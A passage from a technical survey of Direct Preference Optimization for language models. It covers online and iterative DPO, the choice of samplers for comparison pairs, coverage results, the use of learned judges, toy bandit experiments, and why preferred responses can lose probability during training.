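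1. Sample two responses to each prompt, usually from the current policy π_θ.
2. Get a verdict on each pair from a human or a judge model.
3. Lower the DPO loss on the new comparisons, with a single gradient step or a longer training run.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Step 3 treats the sampled responses as ordinary data, so the gradient leaves out the effect of policy changes on which pairs come up next. Versions with a few large batches are often called iterative DPO.

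Developers must also decide whether to keep the original reference policy or replace it with the latest policy after each round. Replacing it changes the target. If every round reaches its optimum, T rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(Tr/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by T. In the running example at β = 1, two rounds give (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), and five give C 99% of the probability.

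Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that online DPO converges in a toy model where the reference policy is replaced in this way. Each response is a number, its reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. With β = 1 and an initial standard deviation of 1, the first round removes two thirds of the distance between the policy's mean and the target, and ten rounds remove 95%. The distribution also narrows towards a single point, so the policy approaches the highest-reward response rather than π*. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) advises against replacing the reference policy for this reason. From here on, the reference policy stays fixed.

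### What new comparisons can repair

When the recovery proof's assumptions hold, online sampling changes the speed of training but not its destination.

Collecting new comparisons matters more when the original data have gaps. If training has moved most of the probability to a response that nobody has compared, that response appears in nearly every pair of the next round, and labellers judge it. If only A and B have been compared in the running example, 32% of new pairs sampled from π_ref would compare C with A or B.

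New verdicts can also stop the reward gap from growing endlessly in pairs with a single verdict, because a Bradley–Terry labeller sometimes picks the worse response. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring response gives the same verdict every time. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, note that common implementations use this kind of judge. They instead train on both possible verdicts, weighted by the Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from a reward model's scores.

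If no single reward fits the preferences, new sampling changes which pairs the policy fits best, but the policy still can't fit them all. A response that the sampler practically never produces will not appear in the new data either.

### Choosing pairs for faster convergence

Shi, Zhou and Du calculate how quickly DPO converges to π* with different samplers. They assume a tabular softmax policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. Exact gradients amount to having unlimited preference labels at every update, so the convergence rates are per update rather than per comparison. They define the error as the largest difference between the true reward gap for a pair of responses and the gap in DPO's implicit reward.

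The baseline sampler draws both responses uniformly from the list. DPO-Mix-R combines uniform pairs with tilted pairs, in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r). This requires the true rewards r, so DPO-Mix-P uses the implicit reward f instead. The table gives the proven upper bounds on the error.

| Updates | Uniform: 0.588^T | Mix-P: 0.611^(2^T − 1) | Mix-R: 0.5^(2^T − 1) |
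|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

The difference comes from the shape of σ. A pair's push on the policy is proportional to the error in its predicted win probability, which is roughly the error in the reward gap times σ′, the slope of σ. That slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.105 at a gap of 2, so widely separated pairs correct themselves slowly. The mixed samplers draw each pair in proportion to 1/σ′, which cancels the slope. They can do this with two kinds of pair because

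1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

where the uniform pairs supply the 2 and the tilted pairs supply the exponentials. A gradient step of the right size then removes the whole first-order error and leaves a term proportional to its square. With half that step size, the first-order error would only halve at each update.

Uniform sampling cannot converge as fast. For three responses with rewards 0, ⅓ and 1, Shi, Zhou and Du prove that the error shrinks by at most a constant factor per update, for any step size in the range they allow. The advantage comes from better optimisation, not from extra information in the pairs, since Newton's method, which also corrects for the slope, would converge just as fast near the optimum on uniformly sampled pairs.

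The guarantee is weaker when gradients are noisy. If the noise is small enough, Mix-R and a modified Mix-P bring the typical error below 14 times the noise scale. At a noise scale of 0.001, for example, the typical error is below 0.014 after nine updates. Whether uniform sampling does worse under noise is an open question.

The simulations used bandit problems with 20 actions, β = 3 and rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, so many rewards fell outside the theorem's range. With exact gradients, both mixed samplers reduced the error much faster than uniform sampling, until numerical rounding stopped further progress. They still outperformed uniform sampling with noisy gradients. Most of the improvement came from the tilted pairs, but the advantage was unstable without the uniform ones.

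For language models, Shi, Zhou and Du replaced the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. After three rounds on safety-related prompts, the win rate over the starting model was 73.3% with pairs from the reference policy, 78.3% with pairs from the current policy, and 80.7% with the mixed sampler. Switching from the reference policy to the current policy accounted for 5.0 points of the 7.4-point gain.

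### PILAF and the gradient of the true objective

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, apply the same correction to pairs from the current policy. PILAF stands for policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback. It uses two tilted versions of the policy:

π⁺ ∝ π_θ exp(f) = π_θ^(1+β) π_ref^(−β)

π⁻ ∝ π_θ exp(−f) = π_θ^(1−β) π_ref^β.

The sampler draws both responses from π_θ with probability 1/(1 + α), where α is the average of exp(f(y) − f(y′)) over pairs from π_θ. Otherwise, it draws one from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. At π* in the running example with β = 1, π⁺ is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), π⁻ is the reference policy, and the sampler uses π⁺ and π⁻ 64% of the time.

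To see what this achieves, write Δr for the true reward gap between y and y′, and Δf for the implicit one. The gradient of the penalised objective J is

∇J = ½ E[ ( ∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y′) ) · ( Δr − Δf ) ],

averaged over pairs from the current policy. The online DPO gradient has the same form, with the opposite sign and a positive constant, but it contains σ(Δr) − σ(Δf) where ∇J has Δr − Δf. PILAF draws each pair in proportion to π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) / σ′(Δf). This cancels the slope again, so lowering the DPO loss approximately follows the gradient of J.

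Shi, Song and colleagues bound the error in this approximation. Each pair's contribution is off by a factor 1 + ε, where

|ε| ≤ δ / ( 6√3 · σ′(R_max + δ) ).

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and δ is the largest error in the implicit reward gaps. At δ = 0.1, the bound on ε is 0.05 if R_max is 1, but 234 if R_max is 10.

Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, a pair with a true gap of 1 gets 92% of its correct weight and a pair with a gap of 10 gets 20%. Overshooting is more dangerous, because if the policy has wrongly separated two equally good responses by 10 units, their pair gets about 1,100 times its correct weight. Shi, Song and colleagues warn that training can then slow down or diverge. In their test with GPT-2 and reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF clearly outperformed online DPO at the largest scale.

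Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This version reached higher rewards with less divergence from the reference policy than the other samplers, and it cut annotation and computing costs by over 40% in iterative DPO.

### When the policy class is too weak

Shi, Song and colleagues show that online DPO with PILAF can fail to find the best policy in a restricted class, even if PILAF makes DPO follow the gradient of J. RLHF with an exact reward model does find it. Their example uses the earlier policy class, with probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) and a uniform reference policy, but limits θ to between −2 and 2. The rewards are 12, 12 and 0, and β = 1. RLHF again moves away from the uniform policy, this time to one end of the range. Online DPO with PILAF stays at the uniform policy, as offline DPO does.

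The approximation is inaccurate here because the reward gap is so large. As in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, win rates are nearly the same for different large gaps, and the tie between the two good responses keeps pulling θ back to zero.

This failure depends on β. RLHF leaves the uniform policy when R > 3β, where R is the reward of the two good responses. Online DPO leaves it when the good responses' win rate over the bad one exceeds one half by more than 3β/4. This is impossible at β = 1, because the threshold is 0.75 and a win rate can exceed one half by at most 0.5. In the earlier version of the problem, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the win rate exceeds one half by 0.23 and the threshold is 0.075. Once sampling noise moves θ away from zero, online DPO goes to θ ≈ 10 or θ ≈ −10, the same policies that RLHF finds. New comparisons therefore fix the failure of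 offline DPO in that problem.

The other result favours online DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, keep β = 1, and give the reward model the same limits as the policy. Offline DPO and RLHF then both reach θ ≈ 0.76, agreeing as they did in the earlier case of identical limits. Comparisons of responses 2 and 3 keep θ low because response 2 usually wins them. In online DPO, response 1 becomes more common as θ rises, so those comparisons become rarer and θ continues to 2, the best value in the class.

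| Problem | J, offline DPO | J, online DPO | J, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 12, 12, 0; β = 1; exact reward model | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Rewards 1, 1, 0; β = 0.1; exact reward model | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Rewards 24, 12, 0; β = 1; reward model as limited as the policy | 15.6 | 20.3 | 15.6 |

In the last row, online DPO has an advantage in data as well as in method, because RLHF's reward model isn't trained on the new comparisons. If developers refitted the reward model on those comparisons after each round, RLHF would produce the same policies as DPO trained in rounds.

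### Coverage that improves from round to round

With finite data, sampling from the current policy can also make each batch cover π* better than the last. Kim, Yun and colleagues study log-linear policies, assuming that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains π*. In this setting, the error after each round depends on how well the previous policy covered π*. If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to π*, the next batch covers π* better and reduces the error further.

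Let C be the worst coverage of π* by any policy within the starting distance R, and let ε be the target error in the policy's parameters. If β is of order 1/R, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of features, the required numbers of comparisons are

C/ε² offline, and the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) online.

For R = 10, C = 22,000 and ε = 0.01, the totals are about 220 million comparisons offline and one million online. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but the phrase applies only to the factor that multiplies 1/ε². Both totals still grow like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so the online total stays smaller by a factor of about C/R².

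Each batch must also contain at least about C comparisons, so online DPO needs many comparisons to get started if π_ref almost never produces good responses. A further assumption is that samples from π* vary enough to be informative. At β = 0.1 in the running example, π* gives response C so often that only about one pair in 7,300 contains two different responses.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also design a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed distribution chosen to keep the worst-case uncertainty about any response low. Computing that distribution exactly requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for language models.

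In a summarisation test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO kept improving over five rounds. DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data levelled off early and then got slightly worse.

### Better responses and stronger gradients

Developers often sample several responses and keep the best. Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse this in their bell-curve model by pairing the best of K responses with an ordinary one. If the policy's centre is d standard deviations from the target, then for large K the curvature of the loss is about (d² + 1)/2 times its value with ordinary pairs. At d = 3 the curvature is five times as large, which speeds up optimisation, but at the target it is half as large. Best-of-K sampling should therefore help most early in training.

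The claim about gradients is less secure. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that best-of-K sampling raises an upper bound on the gradient's size when the policy is far from the target, but a higher bound does not guarantee a larger gradient. The gains in their language-model test were modest. A model trained on improved winning responses beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round raised this to 58.6%.

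### Who supplies the verdicts

In all these theorems, the verdicts follow the true reward exactly. In the language-model tests, a reward model provides them.

| Study | Model trained | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Zhou and Du | Alpaca 7B, OpenLLaMA 3B | FsfairX reward model |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork reward model |
| Shi, Song and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large harmlessness model |
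| Kim, Yun and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, Llama 3 8B | Pythia 6.9B reward model, ArmoRM |
| Kim, Bai and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | Skywork reward model |

Using a reward model to label new comparisons is reasonable in a controlled test, because researchers can define its scores as the truth. In ordinary use, a learned judge brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove. Even if everything else goes well, online DPO then converges to the regularised optimum for the judge's reward, the same target as two-stage RLHF with that reward model.

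*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested how much the judge contributes. One reward model served as the true reward and labelled a fixed dataset. Offline DPO trained directly on that dataset. Iterative DPO first fitted a separate judge to the same data, then used it to label new responses, so it had no extra information about the true reward. Its average win rate was still 72.7%, against 63.3% for offline DPO.

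They also trained a policy on the original pairs, with labels softened by the judge's estimated probabilities. This policy reached 68.0% without any new responses, about half of the improvement. The separate judge evidently captured more information from the comparisons than DPO's implicit reward did, so new samples alone do not explain the success of iterative DPO.

Relying on a judge is risky when the original labels are poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, the average win rate fell to 37.6% for offline DPO and 11.3% for iterative DPO. Iterative DPO got worse with each round, as the policy trained on more of the judge's mistakes.

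## Tests in small bandit problems

In the language-model tests described so far, nobody could compute π*, so a higher win rate could mean a policy closer to π* or further from it. In a bandit problem with a few responses, researchers can choose the true rewards, calculate π* exactly, and break one assumption of the recovery proof while keeping the others. If DPO then misses π*, the test shows that this failure can happen and what causes it. It does not measure how often the failure happens in large models, which have far more responses and share parameters between them in complicated ways.

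### Choosing a measure

Nika and colleagues define two shortfalls. The first is the gap between a policy's average reward and the highest possible average reward. The second is the gap between the policy's J and the J of π*. Only the second is zero at π*. It equals β times the policy's KL divergence from π*, so it also measures how far the policy is from π*.

The table shows both applied to the running example at β = 1, along with the DPO loss on a dataset in which the three pairs are equally common and the better response always wins.

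| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Shortfall in reward | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| π* (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Nearly always C (0.001, 0.009, 0.99) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The policy in the last row has the lowest loss, so anyone who watched only the training loss would pick it. Its reward is almost the highest possible, but its J is worse than the untrained policy's.

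Holding back some comparisons for evaluation doesn't reliably solve this. When Barla and colleagues trained language models with DPO, stopping at the lowest evaluation loss gave a model with a lower win rate than others from the same run.

The total probability of responses that appear in no comparison is also worth recording because it helps explain a shortfall in J. It doesn't measure optimality, since π* may favour such a response.

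### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues used a small problem to illustrate their theorem that DPO has solutions RLHF cannot produce. It has eight prompts and eight possible responses, and the best response to each prompt is the one with the same number. The policy and the reward model are small neural networks, and a random dataset covers only some of the response pairs for each prompt.

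DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO gave that response a low probability and found the diagonal, although its reward model also scored some uncompared responses too highly.

Shared weights are the most likely cause of the rise. With a separate logit for each response and a uniform starting policy, DPO can't reduce the total probability of the compared responses, as explained earlier. The starting value of 0.11 is close to the 0.125 of a uniform policy, so the value probably would not have doubled with separate logits.

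Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's better result to its KL penalty, which is computed on responses sampled from the policy. But unlike DPO, PPO also uses a second network for the reward, which extrapolates differently to responses that were never compared. The test doesn't separate these two explanations. It also compares the policies with the diagonal, which marks the highest reward, rather than with π*.

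### DPO and IPO with three responses

Azar and colleagues tested whether β still controls the policy when each pair of responses is compared only once. Their policy chooses among three responses, a, b and c, with one logit for each. In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, once each. They trained the policy with DPO and IPO for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

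DPO converged on always answering a, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was larger. For a uniform reference policy, the exact solutions are as follows.

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) |
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.96, 0.03, 0.00) |

This experiment shows that β no longer affects DPO, but it can't show how far DPO is from π* because it has no true reward. Suppose instead that the three responses are equally good, so that π* is the uniform reference policy at every β. Three random verdicts still rank the responses consistently 75% of the time, and DPO then always gives the top-ranked response. Its shortfall in J is β log 3, or 1.10 at β = 1.

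In a second experiment, one response, c, never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushes c's probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result. It contains only one win for a over b and one for b over a, so with a uniform reference policy DPO would leave the policy unchanged. The missing entry is probably a loss for c. If b also beats c once, DPO's probabilities for (a, b, c) approach (0.5, 0.5, 0), and IPO's at β = 1 are about (0.38, 0.38, 0.23). Both match the reported results.

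### A four-response result that is hard to reproduce

Azar and colleagues also tested four responses, with preferences among the first three forming a cycle. Response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 75%, and 3 beats 1 in 75%. Response 4 beats each of the others in 75%. At β = 0.1, IPO chose response 4, but DPO chose response 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate, which corresponds to very large log-odds.

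That explanation doesn't work if all pairs are equally common and the data are unlimited. In that case, DPO ranks responses by their average win rate, as explained in the section on preferences that no single reward fits. Response 4 wins 75% of its comparisons with the others, and response 1 wins 50%. Solving for the implicit rewards gives about 0.83 for response 4 and −0.02 for response 1, so at β = 0.1 DPO should choose response 4 more than 99.9% of the time.

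DPO can rank response 1 first if labellers compare it with response 2 far more often than they compare the other pairs. Unequal or limited sampling may therefore explain the published result. DPO is sensitive to which pairs the data contain, but this example doesn't show that it fails to favour a clear overall winner.

### Three responses with poor coverage

The experiments by Barla and colleagues do have known rewards. The three responses have average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, with random variation around each, so response 2 is the best. Both responses in each comparison come from a data distribution that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The two tests differ in the reference policy.

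| | Matching reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0.04, 0.93, 0.03) | (0.00025, 0.00025, 0.9995) |
| DPO | Worse than the other two | Fails |
| χPO | Works | Fails |
| PEPO | Works | Works with enough data |

DPO has too few useful comparisons because about 86% of the pairs contain response 2 twice. Only about seven in 100 comparisons are between response 1 and response 2. If the random variation is drawn anew for each comparison, response 2 is preferred in about 59% of these, and there is about a 31% chance that response 1 is preferred in most of the seven. In the mismatched test β is 0.001, so even a small error in the estimated rewards makes DPO assign almost no probability to response 2, though more data would correct this.

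χPO fails for a different reason. Barla and colleagues explain that it treats response 2 as uncertain because the reference policy rarely produces it, even though the data contain it constantly. The exact solution shows that this is more than an estimation problem. With the true average rewards and β = 0.001, the χPO optimum gives response 2 a probability of only 12% and response 3 nearly all the rest. The KL-regularised optimum gives response 2 practically 100%. Unlimited data would therefore leave χPO on the wrong response.

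PEPO measures uncertainty by disagreement within its ensemble, so a poor reference policy doesn't mislead it in this way. In another test, with 20 responses, PEPO found the best response in all five runs for every ensemble size tried. An ensemble of three policies worked best, since a larger ensemble leaves fewer comparisons for each member.

These conditions are demanding for DPO because the data are concentrated on one response and, in the mismatched test, there is almost no KL penalty. They suit a test of pessimism, but the methods may rank differently on ordinary datasets.

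### What unlabelled prompts add

The tests above use either no prompt or a short list of prompts. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, studied what happens at prompts that are missing from the preference data. They compared DPO with two versions of reward-model training. One optimises the policy on the prompts in the preference data, and the other uses a larger set of prompts without preference labels.

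In their linear problem a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four responses, numbered 0 to 3. The reward of response a is

r(s,a) = (a + 1) cos(πs) + 2 sin(πs) / (a + 1),

where π is the ordinary constant. Response 3 is best when s is below about 0.35, and response 0 is best above that. The policy trains on 20 comparisons with β = 0.01. In a second version the policy gets different features from the reward model, with sine and cosine exchanged, and can no longer represent π*. A third problem uses neural networks, prompts with 50 coordinates, ten responses and 50 comparisons.

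The table gives the shortfall in average reward. The last column uses ten times as many unlabelled prompts as there are comparisons.

| Problem | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, more prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear problem, the uniform reference policy has an average reward of 0.66, and the best possible is 1.86. DPO therefore achieves about 93% of the possible improvement with the same features and 59% with different ones.

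Li and colleagues read the first row as evidence that training on responses and prompts outside the preference data helps even when the policy and reward models have equally good features. But the policy class and the reward class match in that problem, so the exact solutions of DPO and RLHF are the same, as in the linear bandits of Shi, Song and colleagues. Extra prompts don't change the solution, because the policy class contains the optimum for the fitted reward at every prompt.

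The small differences in the first row must therefore come from training that stopped before reaching the optimum. That is plausible at β = 0.01, where the policy's weights have to grow to 100 times the reward model's weights.

The other two rows are better evidence. With different features, the policy class is too weak but the reward class is adequate, which is the case where theory predicts an advantage for RLHF. In the neural problem, doubling the number of prompts cuts the shortfall from 0.323 to 0.197, and further prompts help little. The new prompts make the policy follow the reward model where it would otherwise extrapolate on its own, although they add no information about the true reward.

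### When caution is nearly optimal

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, tested their method, VPO, on two bandit problems. VPO adjusts the fitted reward function according to how much a policy could gain under it. It favours reward functions with smaller possible gains when the dataset is fixed, which makes it cautious, and ones with larger possible gains when it can collect new comparisons, which makes it explore.

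The simpler problem has ten responses with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other has 50 responses, prompts with two coordinates, and rewards that are linear in ten features. The baseline fits the rewards by maximum likelihood. Cen and colleagues don't call it DPO, but in the ten-response problem, if each response has its own logit, fully trained DPO would return the same policy as fitting the rewards this way and then solving the KL-regularised problem exactly.

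Over 50 runs on fixed data, both methods improved as the dataset grew, and VPO's shortfall was consistently smaller. With new comparisons, VPO lost slightly more reward in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run.

The ten-response problem, however, favours a cautious method. At β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e, so π* stays close to π_ref. On average, π_ref scores only about 0.04 below π* on J. A rough calculation suggests that the maximum-likelihood policy needs 200 or more comparisons before its sampling error falls below that. VPO's fixed-data version pulls the policy towards π_ref, which is already a good policy in this problem. Cen and colleagues chose the values of β to make the differences between the methods easier to see.

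Pessimistic training can leave a policy short of the optimum even when data are plentiful. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of DPO that optimises against the worst case in a calibrated range of possible rewards. They used known rewards and rankings of four responses, and measured the shortfall in J. Adding unlabelled examples reduced the shortfall at first, but it then levelled off above zero, as their theory predicts for a fixed amount of calibration data. The shortfall levelled off at a higher value when they replaced the calibrated range with every possible distribution over rankings.

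Liu and colleagues also checked the optimiser separately. In all 15 runs of that check, the training objective came within 10⁻⁸ of its best possible value. A similar check in the comparison by Li and colleagues would have shown whether the small differences in the matched problem came from the methods or from unfinished training.

In all these problems, a response is a single choice, so the tests can't reveal errors in the values of partial responses. Nika and colleagues extend their theory to deterministic problems with several steps, using a modified DPO loss. A multi-step test can be small, since π* takes only a few lines to calculate in the earlier example of a response that begins with token a or token b.

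### Plots and their blind spots

Heat maps, like those of Xu and colleagues, use one square to show the probability of each response to each prompt. They make it easy to spot probability on a response that was never compared with another. But each map shows only one moment in training, and readers can't see the difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001, which can greatly affect the KL divergence.

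Azar and colleagues plot each response's probability against the training step. Unlike a final score, these curves show whether a policy has settled or is still changing. Li and colleagues plot each response's probability against the prompt s and mark the prompts in the preference data. In the version with different features, DPO stays close to the optimal policy near the marked prompts but departs from it elsewhere, a pattern that the average shortfall can't show.

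A reward-space diagram helps to explain misspecification. With three responses, only two reward differences matter, so each reward function can be drawn as a point in a plane. The one-parameter policy class used earlier is a straight line in that plane, and the true reward is a point off the line. Changing the number of comparisons for each pair moves DPO's solution along the line. The diagram is hard to extend beyond three or four responses.

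A plot of average reward against KL divergence can show that a policy is not optimal, however many responses there are. The regularised optima for different values of β form a curve, and no policy can lie above it. In the running example, DPO trained only on comparisons of A and B reaches an average reward of 0.90 at a divergence of 0.10, where the curve is at about 1.06. The policy lies below the curve, so it is not π* for any β.

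A point on the curve is weaker evidence of recovery. The less careful labellers in the earlier example led DPO at β = 1 to the optimum for β = 2, which lies on the curve but at the wrong point for β = 1. The slope of the curve at each point equals the β for which that point is optimal, so a plot can reveal this error if it marks the point for the intended β.

A simplified model can also hide a problem completely. *DPO Demo*, an interactive web page at Oakland University, shows the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the strength of each update during training. It treats the log-probability of each whole response as a separate number that training can change freely. This makes the arithmetic of an update easy to follow, but the probabilities need not sum to 1.

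Suppose the winning response starts at a probability of 0.1 and the losing one at 0.8, and training raises the winner's log-probability by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1. Their probabilities become 0.27 and 0.29, and the remaining 0.43 is not assigned to any response. In a softmax policy with a third response at 0.1, the same change to the logits gives 0.41, 0.44 and 0.15. The third response's probability rises by half, although it appears in no comparison. The demo also can't show the winner's probability falling, because each update raises the winner's log-probability directly.

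## Toy models of training: why preferred responses can lose probability

So far we have mostly considered where the DPO loss has its minimum. The path of training also matters, because developers usually stop before reaching a minimum, and there may not be one when each pair of responses is labelled only once. During training, the preferred response often becomes less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset falls along with the loss.

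Preferred responses can lose a lot of probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The loss measures only the gap between the two, which grew from 12 to 129.

### The effect of one gradient step

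Take a single comparison. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x) with respect to the parameters, and m for the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l. Differentiating the loss, −log σ(m), gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) ( s_w − s_l ).

Gradient descent with a small learning rate η therefore moves the parameters by ηβσ(−m)(s_w − s_l). To a first approximation, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this step:

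change in log π(y_w) ≈ ηβσ(−m) ( s_w·s_w − s_w·s_l )

change in log π(y_l) ≈ ηβσ(−m) ( s_w·s_l − s_l·s_l ).

The preferred response loses probability when s_w·s_l is greater than s_w·s_w, where s_w and s_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The margin still grows, because the preferred response's change in log-probability minus the rejected response's change is proportional to the squared length of s_w − s_l.

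*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a condition of this kind and calls the effect gradient entanglement. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the rates of change for a wide family of losses, including DPO, which weights the two gradients equally.

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the condition can hold only if s_l is longer than s_w. When it does hold, the rejected response also loses probability, and by more than the preferred one. If s_w is longer, both responses can gain probability. β and the current loss affect the size of the step but not its direction.

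If each response has its own logit, s_w·s_w − s_w·s_l equals 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is positive unless the preferred response has all the probability. A step on a pair can therefore lower the probability of its preferred response only if responses share parameters, which the drift to unseen responses also requires.

### One shared parameter

A simpler version of Song and colleagues' example of shared features has three responses and one parameter θ. Each response has probability proportional to e^(θφ), where φ is a fixed feature of that response. The preferred response has φ = 1, the rejected one has φ = 0, and a third response, which appears in no comparison, has φ = 3. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0), and β = 1.

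In this model, the gradient of a response's log-probability is its feature minus the policy's average feature. At the start the average is 4/3, so s_w = −1/3 and s_l = −4/3. Their overlap is 4/9, which is larger than the overlap of s_w with itself, 1/9, so the condition holds and the preferred response loses probability from the first step.

At θ = 1, the preferred response's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.11 and the rejected response's to 0.04, while that of the third response, which was not compared, has risen to 0.84. The loss on a win for the preferred response has still fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, because that response is now 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Raising θ is the only way to increase this ratio, but it also moves probability from both responses to the third.

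If the third response's feature is 1.2 instead of 3, the preferred response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.39 at θ ≈ 1.3, then falls to 0.27 at θ = 5 and 0.12 at θ = 10. The fall begins when the third response is common enough to push the average feature above 1. If the preferred response wins 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at θ = 1/β. Training at β = 1 therefore ends at θ = 1, while the probability is still rising, but training at β = 0.1 continues to θ = 10, where the probability has fallen to 0.12.

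Larger models can show a similar curve. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily.

### Four prompts and ten responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, studied the rise and fall in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses. The policy is a three-layer neural network that outputs a probability for each response. Responses 1 to 4 are each the best answer to one prompt, responses 5 to 8 serve as rejected responses, and responses 9 and 10 appear in no comparison. The best answer wins every comparison it is in.

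In the main run, the first eight responses start with a probability of 0.12 each, which leaves 0.04 for responses 9 and 10 together. Early in training, the preferred responses gain probability while the rejected ones lose it. Later the preferred responses lose probability too, and it moves to responses 9 and 10. Probability similarly moved to a response that was not in any comparison in Xu, Fu and colleagues' eight-prompt test.

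Yan and colleagues then varied the starting probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. They used 0.12 to represent a response sampled from the policy itself (on-policy) and 0.02 to represent one from another source (off-policy). Of the four combinations, the problem was mildest when both responses were on-policy. The best response then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability leaked to the unseen responses. They explain that an on-policy rejected response has further to fall before its probability nearly vanishes. But the settings also differ in how much probability the two unseen responses start with. Together they start with 4% if all eight compared responses start at 0.12, and 84% if all eight start at 0.02. This difference alone could make leakage worse.

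Yan and colleagues' explanation of the decline is also doubtful. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and find that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). If the preferred response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 400. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses. However, training doesn't change probabilities directly; it changes the model's parameters. The same factor of 400 arises when each response has its own logit, and in that case the probability of the preferred response never falls. Yan and colleagues themselves show in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size for both responses.

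They also argue that reward-model training avoids the problem because its gradients for the two rewards are equal and opposite, but so are DPO's gradients for the two implicit rewards. Unlike DPO's probabilities, a reward model's scores don't have to sum to 1, so one response's score can fall without raising the score of an unseen response.

Language models with 13 and 33 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems in four analogous settings. On-policy pairs again did best. For the smaller model, they raised the share of fully correct answers from 32% to 37%, while wholly off-policy pairs lowered it to 27%. Yet the preferred responses lost probability only in the on-policy setting. In the other three they gained probability for both model sizes, so a fall in that probability wasn't what harmed the off-policy models.

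### Which responses gain the probability

The one-parameter example depends on an uncompared response that happens to have a high feature value. Razin and colleagues found such responses in real models. In 2024, they trained three models with DPO, using a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

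| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of No, several forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of No, yes, Yeah |
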